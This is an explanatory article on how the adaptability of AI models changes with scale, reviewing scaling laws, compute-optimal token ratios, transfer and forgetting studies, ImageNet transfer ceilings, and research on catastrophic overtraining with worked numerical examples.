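# Diminishing returns of scale on the adaptability of AI models

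## What scale and adaptability mean, and how each is measured

AI models keep scoring higher on standard benchmarks as they get larger and are trained more. Several lines of research report that their ability to adapt to new tasks, data or environments grows more slowly, stops growing or shrinks, while other studies find the opposite. Much of this apparent conflict depends on what each study measured, because "scale" and "adaptability" each cover several quantities that don't always change together.

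### Scale and prediction loss

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Researchers call this first and longest stage pretraining. All later training is post-training. Fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, continues training on a smaller, specific dataset.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) divides scale into three quantities. N is the number of parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable values inside the network. D is the number of tokens in the training data. C is the computation, measured as the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network and about four more in the backward pass, which is used to work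 out how to change the weights, so C is roughly 6 × N × D. A developer with a fixed amount of computation therefore has to choose between a larger model and more training data.

The usual measure is prediction loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token in a test text before seeing it. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss follows a power law in each of the three quantities when the other two do not limit it. Under a power law, multiplying a quantity by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same percentage. Their exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for computation when the developer divides it optimally. Doubling the parameters thus lowers the loss by about 5%.

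Such a curve is shallow. If a model has a loss of 3 and the exponent is 0.05, giving its successor ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which lowers it by about 11%, to 2.67. The next tenfold increase lowers it by another 11%, to 2.38. The second step reduces the loss by 0.29, compared with 0.33 for the first, and takes ten times as much added computation, so each added unit reduces the loss by about one eleventh as much. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the computation.

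Test scores can follow a similar curve. An older forecast by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave figures for computer programs written by AI. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%, while $1 billion would apparently yield about 80% and $1 trillion only 90%. Record pass rates had already exceeded these figures when the forecast appeared, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. Returns per unit of computation normally diminish in these systems even when every trend holds perfectly, so an adaptability curve that flattens as spending grows does not by itself indicate a problem specific to adaptability.

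*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the power law as a local empirical model whose slope differs between experimental regimes. It also adds a floor below which the loss cannot go. Text is not fully predictable, so some loss would remain for any model.

### The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter

Studies have disagreed about how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size because their fits implied that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights.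 Kaplan's group had lowered it on the same schedule regardless of the length of the run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used was to fit the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the floor, the term with N is the penalty for a finite model and the term with D is the penalty for finite data. The appendix to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out how a constant ratio follows. Since computation fixes the product of N and D, one can replace D by C/(6N) and look for the N with the lowest loss. At that point αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The fitted exponents turn out nearly equal, and if α = β the condition reduces to (D/N)^α = B/A, from which C has disappeared. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is then the same at every budget. With α at about 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A,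 it comes to 20.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used the same amount of computation as that of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is only a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work that found a lower best ratio for higher-quality data.

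Later developers went far beyond 20 tokens per parameter because that ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a small model on many more tokens. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI trends, lists Llama 2-7B (2023) at 286 tokens per parameter and Qwen2.5-32B (2024) at 554 in its dataset *training tokens per parameter*. According to an August 2025 summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which covers models whose weights anyone can download, the ratio has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022, and recent models are at about 20 times the Chinchilla optimum. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) covers 257 base models whose reports state both parameter count and training tokens.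 The median among dense models of 1 to 10 billion parameters was 1,040 tokens per parameter.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a small part of the network. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore look modestly or heavily trained, depending on whether one counts all its parameters or only those active for a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 22 training tokens per parameter by the first count and 400 by the second; for Kimi K2, the figures in Epoch AI's table are 15.5 and 484.

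"More scale" can mean a larger network, more training text for a network of the same size, or both. Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher but was trained on more data with the same amount of computation. A finding about training a small model for longer does not necessarily apply to larger models.

### Adaptability and skill

Adaptability is how much a model improves at something new for a given amount of new data, examples or interaction. This idea owes much to AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which separates skill from the efficiency of acquiring it. If a chess program reaches a certain rating after ten million games and a person reaches it after a thousand, they are equally skilled, but the person needed far less experience. Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, relative to what it started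 with (priors), how much it has practised or seen (experience) and how far the tasks depart from that experience (generalization difficulty). ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests built on this definition, gives a practical reason for measuring efficiency. Developers with unlimited priors or training data can "buy" skill, and a high score is then little evidence of a system's ability to generalize.

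*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, questions whether this captures intelligence as a whole, but concedes that acquiring skills efficiently is at least one manifestation of intelligence. Adaptability can be studied without settling the broader question.

Chollet's definition counts the trillions of tokens that a language model has already processed as experience, while adaptability as defined above counts only the new data. If a model needs half as many examples to master an unfamiliar task after ten times the pretraining, it has become more adaptable, but its efficiency under Chollet's definition may have fallen because so much more experience went into it. Two writers can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether such a model has improved.

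### Five ways to measure it

Researchers measure adaptability in five main ways. Many studies fine-tune several models on the same new dataset and then compare their results. Others measure learning speed by holding a task back from training and counting the examples or training steps a model needs to reach a given level on it. This second measure comes closest to plasticity, a network's ability to learn from new data by changing its weights.

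Researchers can also measure adaptability without changing the model's weights. One way is to put solved examples in the prompt, the text the model receives as input, and record how much its score improves over its score without examples. In an unfamiliar environment, such as a game without instructions, the natural measure is the number of actions the model takes to reach the goal, where fewer is better. Researchers can also compare the model's scores on a familiar test and a new or altered test of similar difficulty. A much lower score on the new test suggests that part of the familiar score depends on that test's similarity to the training data.

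In an early comparison of this last kind, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on one collection of web text and measured the loss on other texts, including Wikipedia and two collections of books. Loss on the other texts fell in parallel with loss on the training collection, with a small gap that grew very slowly. This counts against the idea that larger models improve only on text like their training data, at least up to 1.5 billion parameters. But the models were given nothing new to learn from, so the experiment measured how well existing knowledge carries over, which is at best an indirect sign of how fast a model learns.

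The five measures need not agree. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting does not, so a network that has become hard to retrain might still pick up a pattern quickly from its input. Action counts depend not only on learning but also on exploration, memory and the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The gap between familiar and fresh tests can widen just because answers to the familiar test have leaked into the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to their own language-modelling results because of this risk, since Chinchilla had trained on four times as much data as Gopher.

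Even a single measure can give opposite verdicts on the same two models. The scores that Hoffmann and colleagues report with and without examples in the prompt allow a comparison:

| Test | Model | No examples | With examples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (unfiltered), 5 examples | Gopher | 52.8% | 63.6% | 10.8 |
| TriviaQA (unfiltered), 5 examples | Chinchilla | 67.0% | 73.2% | 6.2 |
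| TruthfulQA, 10 examples | Gopher | 29.5% | 43.7% | 14.2 |
| TruthfulQA, 10 examples | Chinchilla | 43.6% | 66.7% | 23.1 |

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Gopher gained more from the examples than Chinchilla did. Chinchilla started higher and had less left to gain, but that does not explain the whole difference, because the examples also removed a larger share of Gopher's errors (about 23%, compared with 19% of Chinchilla's). On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla gained far more, and it had the higher final score on both tests. Whether Chinchilla is the more adaptable model therefore depends on the test and on whether adaptability is measured by the gain or by the final score. It is also unclear how much of either gain is learning in any deep sense. Five solved trivia questions can hardly teach a model the answer to a sixth, so they presumably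 help mainly by showing what form an answer should take.

### Three claims about diminishing returns

Writers on this subject often move between three claims that need different evidence. The mildest is that gains in adaptability shrink as scale grows. Supporting it requires giving at least three models of increasing scale the same new task and the same amount of new data, and finding that each further multiplication of scale adds less than the one before. Two models are too few to show whether gains are shrinking. The test must also be hard enough to keep scores well below 100%, since any score flattens as it nears that limit. Because loss follows a power law with a small exponent, shrinking gains are noteworthy only if they shrink faster than this general trend predicts.

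A stronger claim is that adaptability rises more slowly than benchmark scores. To test this, researchers must measure both on the same models and in a common unit. Percentage points are unsuitable for this comparison. On WikiText-103, a standard collection of text, Chinchilla's loss was only about 4% lower than Gopher's (converted from the published perplexities of 7.16 and 7.75), yet its MMLU score was 7.6 points higher. Neither number is the true size of the improvement. One workable unit is the factor by which computation would have to grow to produce the same change on each test. Another is the share of the distance to human performance that a model has covered. Leaked test answers can also steepen the benchmark curve and make adaptability appear to rise slowly by comparison.

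The most serious claim is that adaptability falls in absolute terms. A smaller gain technically meets the definition but may only reflect a higher starting point, as Gopher and Chinchilla illustrate on TriviaQA. Much better evidence is a larger or longer-trained model that performs worse than its predecessor after both have adapted to the same new data. Researchers would have to choose the training settings separately for each model, since a learning rate that suits one may damage the other, and repeat the runs to rule out chance. The loss power law does not predict a reversal that survives these checks. Such a result would still apply only to the kind of scale that the study varied. For example, a decline under longer pretraining at a fixed size would not show whether a larger network trained on the same text would also decline.

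## Early transfer studies: bigger models adapt better, up to a point

Transfer means using what a model learned from one body of data to do better on another. Most of the basic measurements of how transfer changes with scale date from 2018 to 2023, and they produced two results that seem to conflict. In experiments with language models, larger networks got more out of a given amount of new data, and in experiments with images, they also forgot less while learning new data. But in other image studies, accuracy on a new task sometimes leveled off while accuracy on the pretraining task kept rising.

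### Learning more from each example

The result that bigger models adapt better builds on an observation Kaplan and colleagues made alongside the loss power law, that larger models reached any given loss after fewer training steps and fewer tokens. A very large model needed almost 100 times less data than the smallest model able to reach the same loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites these experiments for the claim that larger models are more sample-efficient.

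But the models all started from random weights and learned the same web text, so the result shows only that bigger networks learn faster during pretraining. Testing whether pretraining then helps them learn something else quickly requires a second dataset.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used computer code in the Python language. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, in a wide range of sizes. One group of models learned Python from scratch. A second group first learned 24 billion characters of ordinary text, and a third learned an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. The researchers then fine-tuned the second and third groups on Python datasets of different sizes. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed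 to reach the same loss. They called this quantity the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it follows

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. The formula holds only when Python is scarce, which they defined as at most a tenth of the data that would bring a model of that size within about 1% of its best possible loss.

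The exponent β, which describes how fast transfer grows with model size, was 0.38 for both kinds of pretraining. Ten times the parameters therefore multiply D_T by 10^0.38, or 2.4. Because β did not change with the pretraining data, Hernandez and colleagues suggested that it depends on the network design and the target data. The exponent α, which describes how fast transfer grows with the amount of fine-tuning data, was 0.18 after pretraining on text and 0.096 after pretraining on the mix. The team interpreted a smaller α as a sign that the pretraining data is closer to the target. The constant k was 19,000 for text and 210,000 for the mix.

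Suppose a model with 40 million parameters has learned ordinary text and then receives 300,000 characters of Python. D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters. Pretraining was worth about 475 times the Python that the model actually received. The same calculation for a larger model and for the other pretraining data gives:

| Parameters | Pretraining data | Effective data transferred | Multiple of the fine-tuning data |
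|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | Text | 142 million characters | 475 |
| 400 million | Text | 342 million characters | 1,140 |
| 40 million | Text and other code | 546 million characters | 1,820 |
| 400 million | Text and other code | 1.3 billion characters | 4,360 |

Hernandez and colleagues marked a multiple of roughly 1,000 on their graph for the case in the first row, so the fitted formula underestimates it by about a factor of two. The comparisons between rows are more informative than the exact values. Making the text-trained model ten times larger raises transfer by a factor of 2.4, and getting the same increase from more Python would take about 130 times as much. Switching the pretraining data from text to the mix helps even more in this example, raising transfer by a factor of 3.8. A model trained only on text would have to be about 34 times larger to match that.

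A large increase in effective data lowers loss only modestly. Hernandez and colleagues proposed replacing the dataset size with D_T in the loss formula of Kaplan and colleagues. If scarce data is the main limit, loss is then proportional to N^−0.036 (0.38 × 0.095 = 0.036). A tenfold larger model would lower the loss by about 8%, compared with 16% when data is plentiful. This is a rough estimate, since the 0.095 comes from English text and the original formula fitted the from-scratch Python runs poorly. The measurements agree with its direction, however. On small Python datasets, from-scratch models stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained models kept improving, though more slowly than the general loss trend.

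The same experiments gave an early sign that pretraining can do harm. When trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models, with about a million parameters, reached a lower loss if they had not been pretrained on ordinary text. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, suggesting that pretraining can leave the weights in a state that adapts poorly. They had not tuned the settings for fine-tuning, and thought that better settings might remove the effect. They also thought that large models might behave differently. Ossification resembles catastrophic overtraining, the later finding that longer pretraining can worsen a model's results after fine-tuning.

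### Forgetting less while learning

Adapting to a new task is less useful if the model gets worse at an old one. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, measured this loss in image classifiers they had pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures. They trained each network on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, then on the other five, and then tested it on the first five again. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five classes, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%.

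A network that hardly changes will forget little, so low forgetting alone is not evidence of adaptability. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore recorded accuracy on both tasks at many points during training and at several learning rates. The best average error over the two tasks fell steadily as the networks grew. To check whether the larger networks forgot less only because they had learned the first task better, the researchers stopped training pretrained networks on that task once their accuracy matched that of networks without pretraining. The pretrained networks still forgot less, and the advantage grew with size. Without pretraining, size made no clear difference.

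Longer pretraining also reduced forgetting in every model and task sequence that Ramasesh and colleagues tried, which contrasts with ossification. They partly attribute this to less overlap between a network's internal representations of different classes, which presumably means that learning one class disturbs the others less. On a scale where zero means no overlap, the average for one network design was 0.907 without pretraining and 0.466 with it, and among pretrained networks, larger ones had less overlap. The evidence is strongest for images and small networks. In a preliminary test on language models, the researchers reported similar forgetting behaviour, but without the steep improvement with size seen in images.

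### Where image transfer levels off

For years, image researchers had competed to raise accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, assuming that better ImageNet networks would also be better at other tasks. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested this assumption in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They adapted 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8%, to 12 other image datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets was 0.99 when they trained only a new final classifier, and 0.96 when they fine-tuned the whole network.

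Pretraining hardly mattered, however, on two datasets of car and aircraft models. The best network reached 93.3% on cars with pretraining and 92.7% without it. Certain training techniques also changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but made the network's fixed features much worse for other tasks, by about as much as the whole difference between the best and worst networks in the study. ImageNet accuracy therefore predicted transfer with fixed features well only when all networks were trained the same way. The training techniques made much less difference when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network.

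Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, studied a much larger range of models and found that gains in adaptability level off. They collected more than 4,800 experiments, mostly from other researchers' earlier work, on networks of three designs with ten million to ten billion parameters. The networks were pretrained on either ImageNet-21k or JFT, a collection of 303 million images in about 18,000 classes. The study covered 25 downstream tasks, which are new tasks that networks adapt to after pretraining. In most tests, the network's weights stayed fixed and only a simple classifier on top of them was trained on the new task, with one to 25 examples per class.

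They fitted the relation between the two error rates with

e_down = k × e_pre^α + e_IR,

where e_pre is the share of pretraining images that the model gets wrong, e_down is the same share on the downstream task, and k, α and e_IR are constants fitted for each case. The last of these, the irreducible error, is the downstream error that would remain if the pretraining error fell to zero. (The k and α here are unrelated to those in the formula for effective data.) To illustrate with invented values, let k be 0.5, α be 1 and e_IR be 0.1. Cutting the pretraining error from 40% to 20% then lowers the downstream error from 30% to 20%. Halving the pretraining error again lowers it only to 15%, and no amount of further progress brings it below 10%.

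Abnar and colleagues fitted this curve to the best downstream results at each level of pretraining accuracy, so that the many mediocre models would not pull it down. For most tasks, the predicted ceiling was well below 100%. The ceiling moved when the researchers changed the pretraining dataset or the number of examples, so ambiguous labels, which could also limit accuracy, cannot be the only cause. The exact ceilings are extrapolations to perfect pretraining accuracy, but the flattening is better established because existing models already showed it on several tasks.

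Because researchers had trained the collected models for many purposes, Abnar and colleagues also ran controlled experiments. They varied model size from about 9 to 324 million parameters, the share of JFT used from 2% to 100%, and training length from 7 to 21 passes through the data. All three changes moved results along the same curve. Once they knew a model's pretraining accuracy, its size, data and training time did little to help predict its downstream accuracy. The curve also flattened when they fine-tuned all the weights on 1,000 examples, so keeping the weights fixed in the main tests did not cause the flattening.

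Settings unrelated to scale could even move pretraining accuracy and accuracy on new tasks in opposite directions. A stronger penalty on large weights in the final layer during pretraining lowered pretraining accuracy but improved results on some new tasks, and the best strength differed for each task. The model with the highest pretraining score may therefore not be the best one to adapt.

The 12 datasets in the earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues all came from the web, like ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt instead used six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical purposes. They tested 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from about 57% to 83%. Among networks above 70%, a gain of ten percentage points on ImageNet went with a gain of about 2.9 points in identifying proteins in cell images and 1.1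 points in identifying animals photographed by camera traps. For melanoma, cassava leaf disease, diabetic eye disease and satellite images of land use, the gain was half a point or less. The correlations were weak, between 0.05 and 0.44, so the individual estimates are imprecise.

Fang and colleagues also checked whether progress on diabetic eye disease had appeared to stop because the networks had reached the best possible score. They compared their results with those of a public competition. Higher-resolution images, more varied training images and additional data raised scores even though newer network designs did not. With these changes, a 50-layer network scored 0.896 on the competition's measure of agreement with clinicians, slightly above the 0.890 of a 152-layer network of the same family. The winning entry, a combination of several models, scored 0.936, so there was clearly room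 for improvement that better ImageNet networks had not achieved.

These two ImageNet studies mainly compare network designs pretrained on one dataset, so they are better evidence about whether benchmark gains transfer than about the effects of scale. Abnar and colleagues provide more direct evidence on scale, and their finding supports the claim that adaptability can rise more slowly than benchmark scores.

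### The role of task similarity

The two sets of results are compatible if larger models transfer better on average, but how much they gain depends on how close the new task is to the pretraining data. Abnar and colleagues found evidence for this by training classifiers on the output of different layers of image networks. Early layers detect simple patterns, such as edges and textures, that are useful for many kinds of pictures, while later layers detect finer features suited to the pretraining classes. The last layers worked best for ImageNet, which resembles JFT, but for microscope images of colorectal tissue, layer 5 or 6 worked better than the last one. Further pretraining seems to improve mainly the later features, so a task that does not use them soon stops benefiting.

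The Python experiments partly support this. Pretraining that included other programming languages transferred far more than pretraining on text alone, at every model size. But β was the same in both cases, so closer pretraining data increased the amount of transfer without changing how quickly it grew with model size. One target language and two kinds of pretraining data are too few to show whether that holds generally. The units also differ. Effective data can keep multiplying while the loss falls by only a few percent, and a graph of accuracy may then look nearly flat.

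Similarity is only a partial explanation. Abnar and colleagues inferred it largely from which layers were useful instead of measuring it independently of the networks, which makes the explanation somewhat circular. It also fits Fang and colleagues' results poorly, because cell images showed a larger gain than pictures of wild animals despite looking much less like ImageNet photographs. "Close to the pretraining data" must mean something more specific than looking alike, perhaps that the task depends on the same kind of fine detail.

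Abnar and colleagues suspected that Kornblith and colleagues had seen a straight line because their networks covered a narrow range of accuracies, over which a curve can look straight. If so, a study of a few models with similar accuracies can miss a ceiling that a wider comparison would reveal.

### Later work on language models

Abnar and colleagues studied only supervised image recognition and left language to future work. Their conclusion that size helps only by raising pretraining accuracy did not hold for the language models in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). These models were trained on artificial text until the pretraining loss stopped improving, and the larger ones did better on downstream tasks even at the same loss.

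*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) returned to transfer between language datasets, but its formula includes only pretraining steps and fine-tuning examples, not model size. It reviews earlier experiments with bilingual language models in which a larger model helped more than additional pretraining data. That agrees with the optimistic result, but it also means that model size and pretraining data may not be interchangeable for adaptation, contrary to the single curve for images.

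The evidence on forgetting has become more mixed. A student project, *How does model size impact catastrophic forgetting in online continual learning?*, cites work by Luo and colleagues in which larger language models forgot more, across a range of 1 to 7 billion parameters. This second-hand account is weak evidence on its own, but other work also qualifies the findings of Ramasesh and colleagues. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites experiments in which longer training removed the benefit of size. Its own results suggest that a key factor in how forgetting varies with scale is feature learning, the extent to which training changes a network's internal representations.

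Forgetting may also be easy to prevent. In *Scaling Laws for Finetuning and Forgetting in LLMs* (2025), mixing as little as 1% of pretraining data into the fine-tuning data kept language models from forgetting what they learned in pretraining. The share of pretraining data had little effect on the loss for the new task. A model that forgets heavily under ordinary fine-tuning may therefore still adapt well with this precaution, and the difference between large and small models could depend partly on whether developers take it.

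Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that loses 50 correct answers in post-training and gains 50 others has the same average as one whose answers did not change. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore count separately the questions a model answered correctly only before post-training and those it answered correctly only afterwards.

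The evidence still favors the view that larger language models need less new data, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the exponent of 0.38 comes from a single target language and from models far smaller than current ones. The ceilings that Abnar and colleagues fitted are also limited in scope. They apply to particular pairs of image datasets, and a developer can raise them by supplying more examples or choosing different pretraining data.

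## Longer pretraining and worse results after fine-tuning

The ossification in the Python experiments affected only very small models, and better fine-tuning settings might have removed it. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a similar effect in a billion-parameter model, even though they chose the learning rate separately for each version. The model improved throughout pretraining, but beyond a certain number of tokens, further pretraining made its fine-tuned versions worse. They call this decline catastrophic overtraining, and use "inflection point" for the token budget at which it starts. Later studies agree that long pretraining can leave a model easier to damage, but attribute much of the problem to pretraining settings.

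### Fine-tuning OLMo at different stages of pretraining

Springer and colleagues compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during pretraining. Fine-tuning an early and a late checkpoint on the same data shows how the pretraining between them affected the result. The researchers used three models with public checkpoints: OLMo-1B (1 billion parameters), OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber-7B (7 billion each). They fine-tuned each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH and TULU, two datasets for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. In separate runs, they used LLaVA, which teaches a model to answer questions about images.

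They then tested the newly trained skill. For instruction tuning, they used AlpacaEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. They also ran ten general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and common sense to see how much earlier ability the model had kept. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that gave the best result on the new skill.

Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B improved steadily on the general benchmarks as pretraining continued. But after instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one with 2.3 trillion. It was also about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI tests. Overall, it performed about as well as the checkpoint from halfway through pretraining, at 1.5 trillion tokens. The scores are averages over three fine-tuning runs,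 which makes chance in fine-tuning a less likely explanation, but all the checkpoints came from a single pretraining run.

When the model was trained on images instead, its score on image questions kept rising with longer pretraining, but it lost more of its general ability. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, this loss was larger than the gain from the extra pretraining. Longer pretraining therefore increased forgetting but did not make the new skill harder to learn, so only the lower AlpacaEval scores are direct evidence that the model adapted less well.

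In OLMo-1B, the declines began after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter. That is far above the Chinchilla ratio of 20 and more than twice the median of 1,040 in Huang and colleagues' survey. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in the 7B OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, which may be too few for a decline to appear. If declines always began at the same ratio, a 7B model would reach that point at about 17.5 trillion tokens, but nobody has established that the ratio is constant.

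### Progressive sensitivity

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call progressive sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model has trained, the more a change of a given size to its weights harms it. To study this under controlled conditions, they trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Their main results are for a model with 30 million parameters, trained on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter.

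They first tested a change unrelated to any task by adding Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, to all the weights and measuring the model's perplexity on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so lower is better. They scaled the noise to the spread of the weights before training, so it was the same size for every token budget. At each noise level, the rise in perplexity grew with the number of pretraining tokens.

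The noisy model's perplexity is the original model's perplexity plus this damage. Early in pretraining, the original model improves faster than the damage grows, so the noisy model improves too. Later, the improvements shrink while the damage keeps growing, until the damage grows faster and the noisy model gets worse with every further token. A graph of its perplexity against pretraining tokens is therefore U-shaped. With more noise, the lowest point comes earlier. The loss power law makes such a turning point plausible, because even slowly growing damage can overtake shrinking improvements unless it also levels off.

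Unlike noise, fine-tuning changes the weights to improve performance on a task, but the pattern was similar. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on math, code, question answering and several classification tasks. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning raised perplexity on web text more in models that had been pretrained longer. When the learning rate was large enough, pretraining beyond some budget also made the fine-tuned models worse at the new task.

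In practice, a developer would choose a learning rate for each model. A fragile model might do better with a lower rate, though a rate that is too low prevents it from learning the new task properly. The results therefore depend on how the best learning rate changes as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the model can keep improving at both the old and the new task. If it falls slowly, the model may still improve at the new task but forget more of the old one. If it stays the same, the model can get worse at both.

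When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for the new task each time, long pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on web text after fine-tuning on math, code and two of the classification datasets. Perplexity on the new task itself rose for only two datasets, both classification, so overtrained models forgot more when fine-tuned on math and code but did not learn those tasks any worse.

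### A linear model of overtraining

Springer and colleagues also studied a network simple enough for them to prove when overtraining must occur. The network multiplies its input by two matrices, and pretraining adjusts both until their product matches a target matrix. The target consists of separate features, each with a strength σ. A network that starts with small weights learns these features one at a time, strongest first, and learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ².

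Now suppose that someone adds noise with variance γ² to every entry of the two matrices, each of which has d rows and d columns. The noise in one matrix gets multiplied by the learned weights in the other, so each learned feature adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss. Learning one more feature therefore changes the loss of the noisy network by

2dγ²σ − σ² = (2dγ² − σ)σ.

A feature stronger than 2dγ² lowers the loss and a weaker one raises it. As an invented example, let a network have three features with strengths of 4, 2 and 0.5, and let 2dγ² be 1. Leaving out a small constant that is the same in every row, the losses are:

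| Features learned | Loss without noise | Loss added by noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.25 | 0 | 20.25 |
| One | 4.25 | 4 | 8.25 |
| Two | 0.25 | 6 | 6.25 |
| Three | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Learning the last feature makes the original network perfect but the noisy network slightly worse. If 2dγ² is 3 instead, the totals are 20.25, 16.25, 18.25 and 19.5, and it is best to stop after one feature. The example reproduces the U-shaped curve and its earlier turning point under stronger noise.

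Springer and colleagues assumed that the fine-tuning task has the same features as the pretraining task, but at different strengths. Fine-tuning moves a learned feature from its pretrained strength, σ_pre, to the strength the new task requires, σ_ft, which raises the pretraining loss by about (σ_ft − σ_pre)². Learning the feature had lowered that loss by σ_pre², so if σ_ft is more than twice σ_pre, the network would have ended with a lower pretraining loss had it never learned the feature. They proved that overtraining is inevitable in this model if the new task differs enough from the old one and nothing limits how far the weights move during fine-tuning.

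Regularization can limit how far fine-tuning changes a network's features. Here it is a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the pretrained network. If fine-tuning runs to completion, a feature settles at (σ_ft + λσ_pre)/(1 + λ), between its pretrained strength σ_pre and the strength σ_ft that the new task requires. Suppose these are 0.5 and 2. Without a penalty, fine-tuning adds 2.25 to the pretraining loss, nine times the 0.25 that learning the feature had saved. With λ = 3, the feature settles at 0.875 and fine-tuning adds only 0.14, so learning the feature in pretraining now gives a net reduction in that loss. But the error on the new task rises from zero to about 1.27. Regularization therefore delays the inflection point while making the network adapt less fully.

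The model explains only part of the OLMo results. In its idealized form, a feature that the network did not learn in pretraining stays at zero during fine-tuning, so longer pretraining can only help with the new task. The proof that overtraining is inevitable concerns the pretraining loss, so it accounts for increased forgetting but not for the lower AlpacaEval scores. Those would need a further explanation, for example that following instructions relies on general abilities that fine-tuning damages.

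### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

The checkpoints of OLMo-1B differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining (learning-rate decay), and the checkpoints came from one run, so those with more tokens had also reached a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is why they lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of training for each of their small models.

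*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that the learning rate decay itself is a major cause, because it makes the pretrained model sharper. Sharpness is how strongly the loss curves upward around the model's current weights. It is measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. In a sharp region, a small change in the weights can raise the loss a lot.

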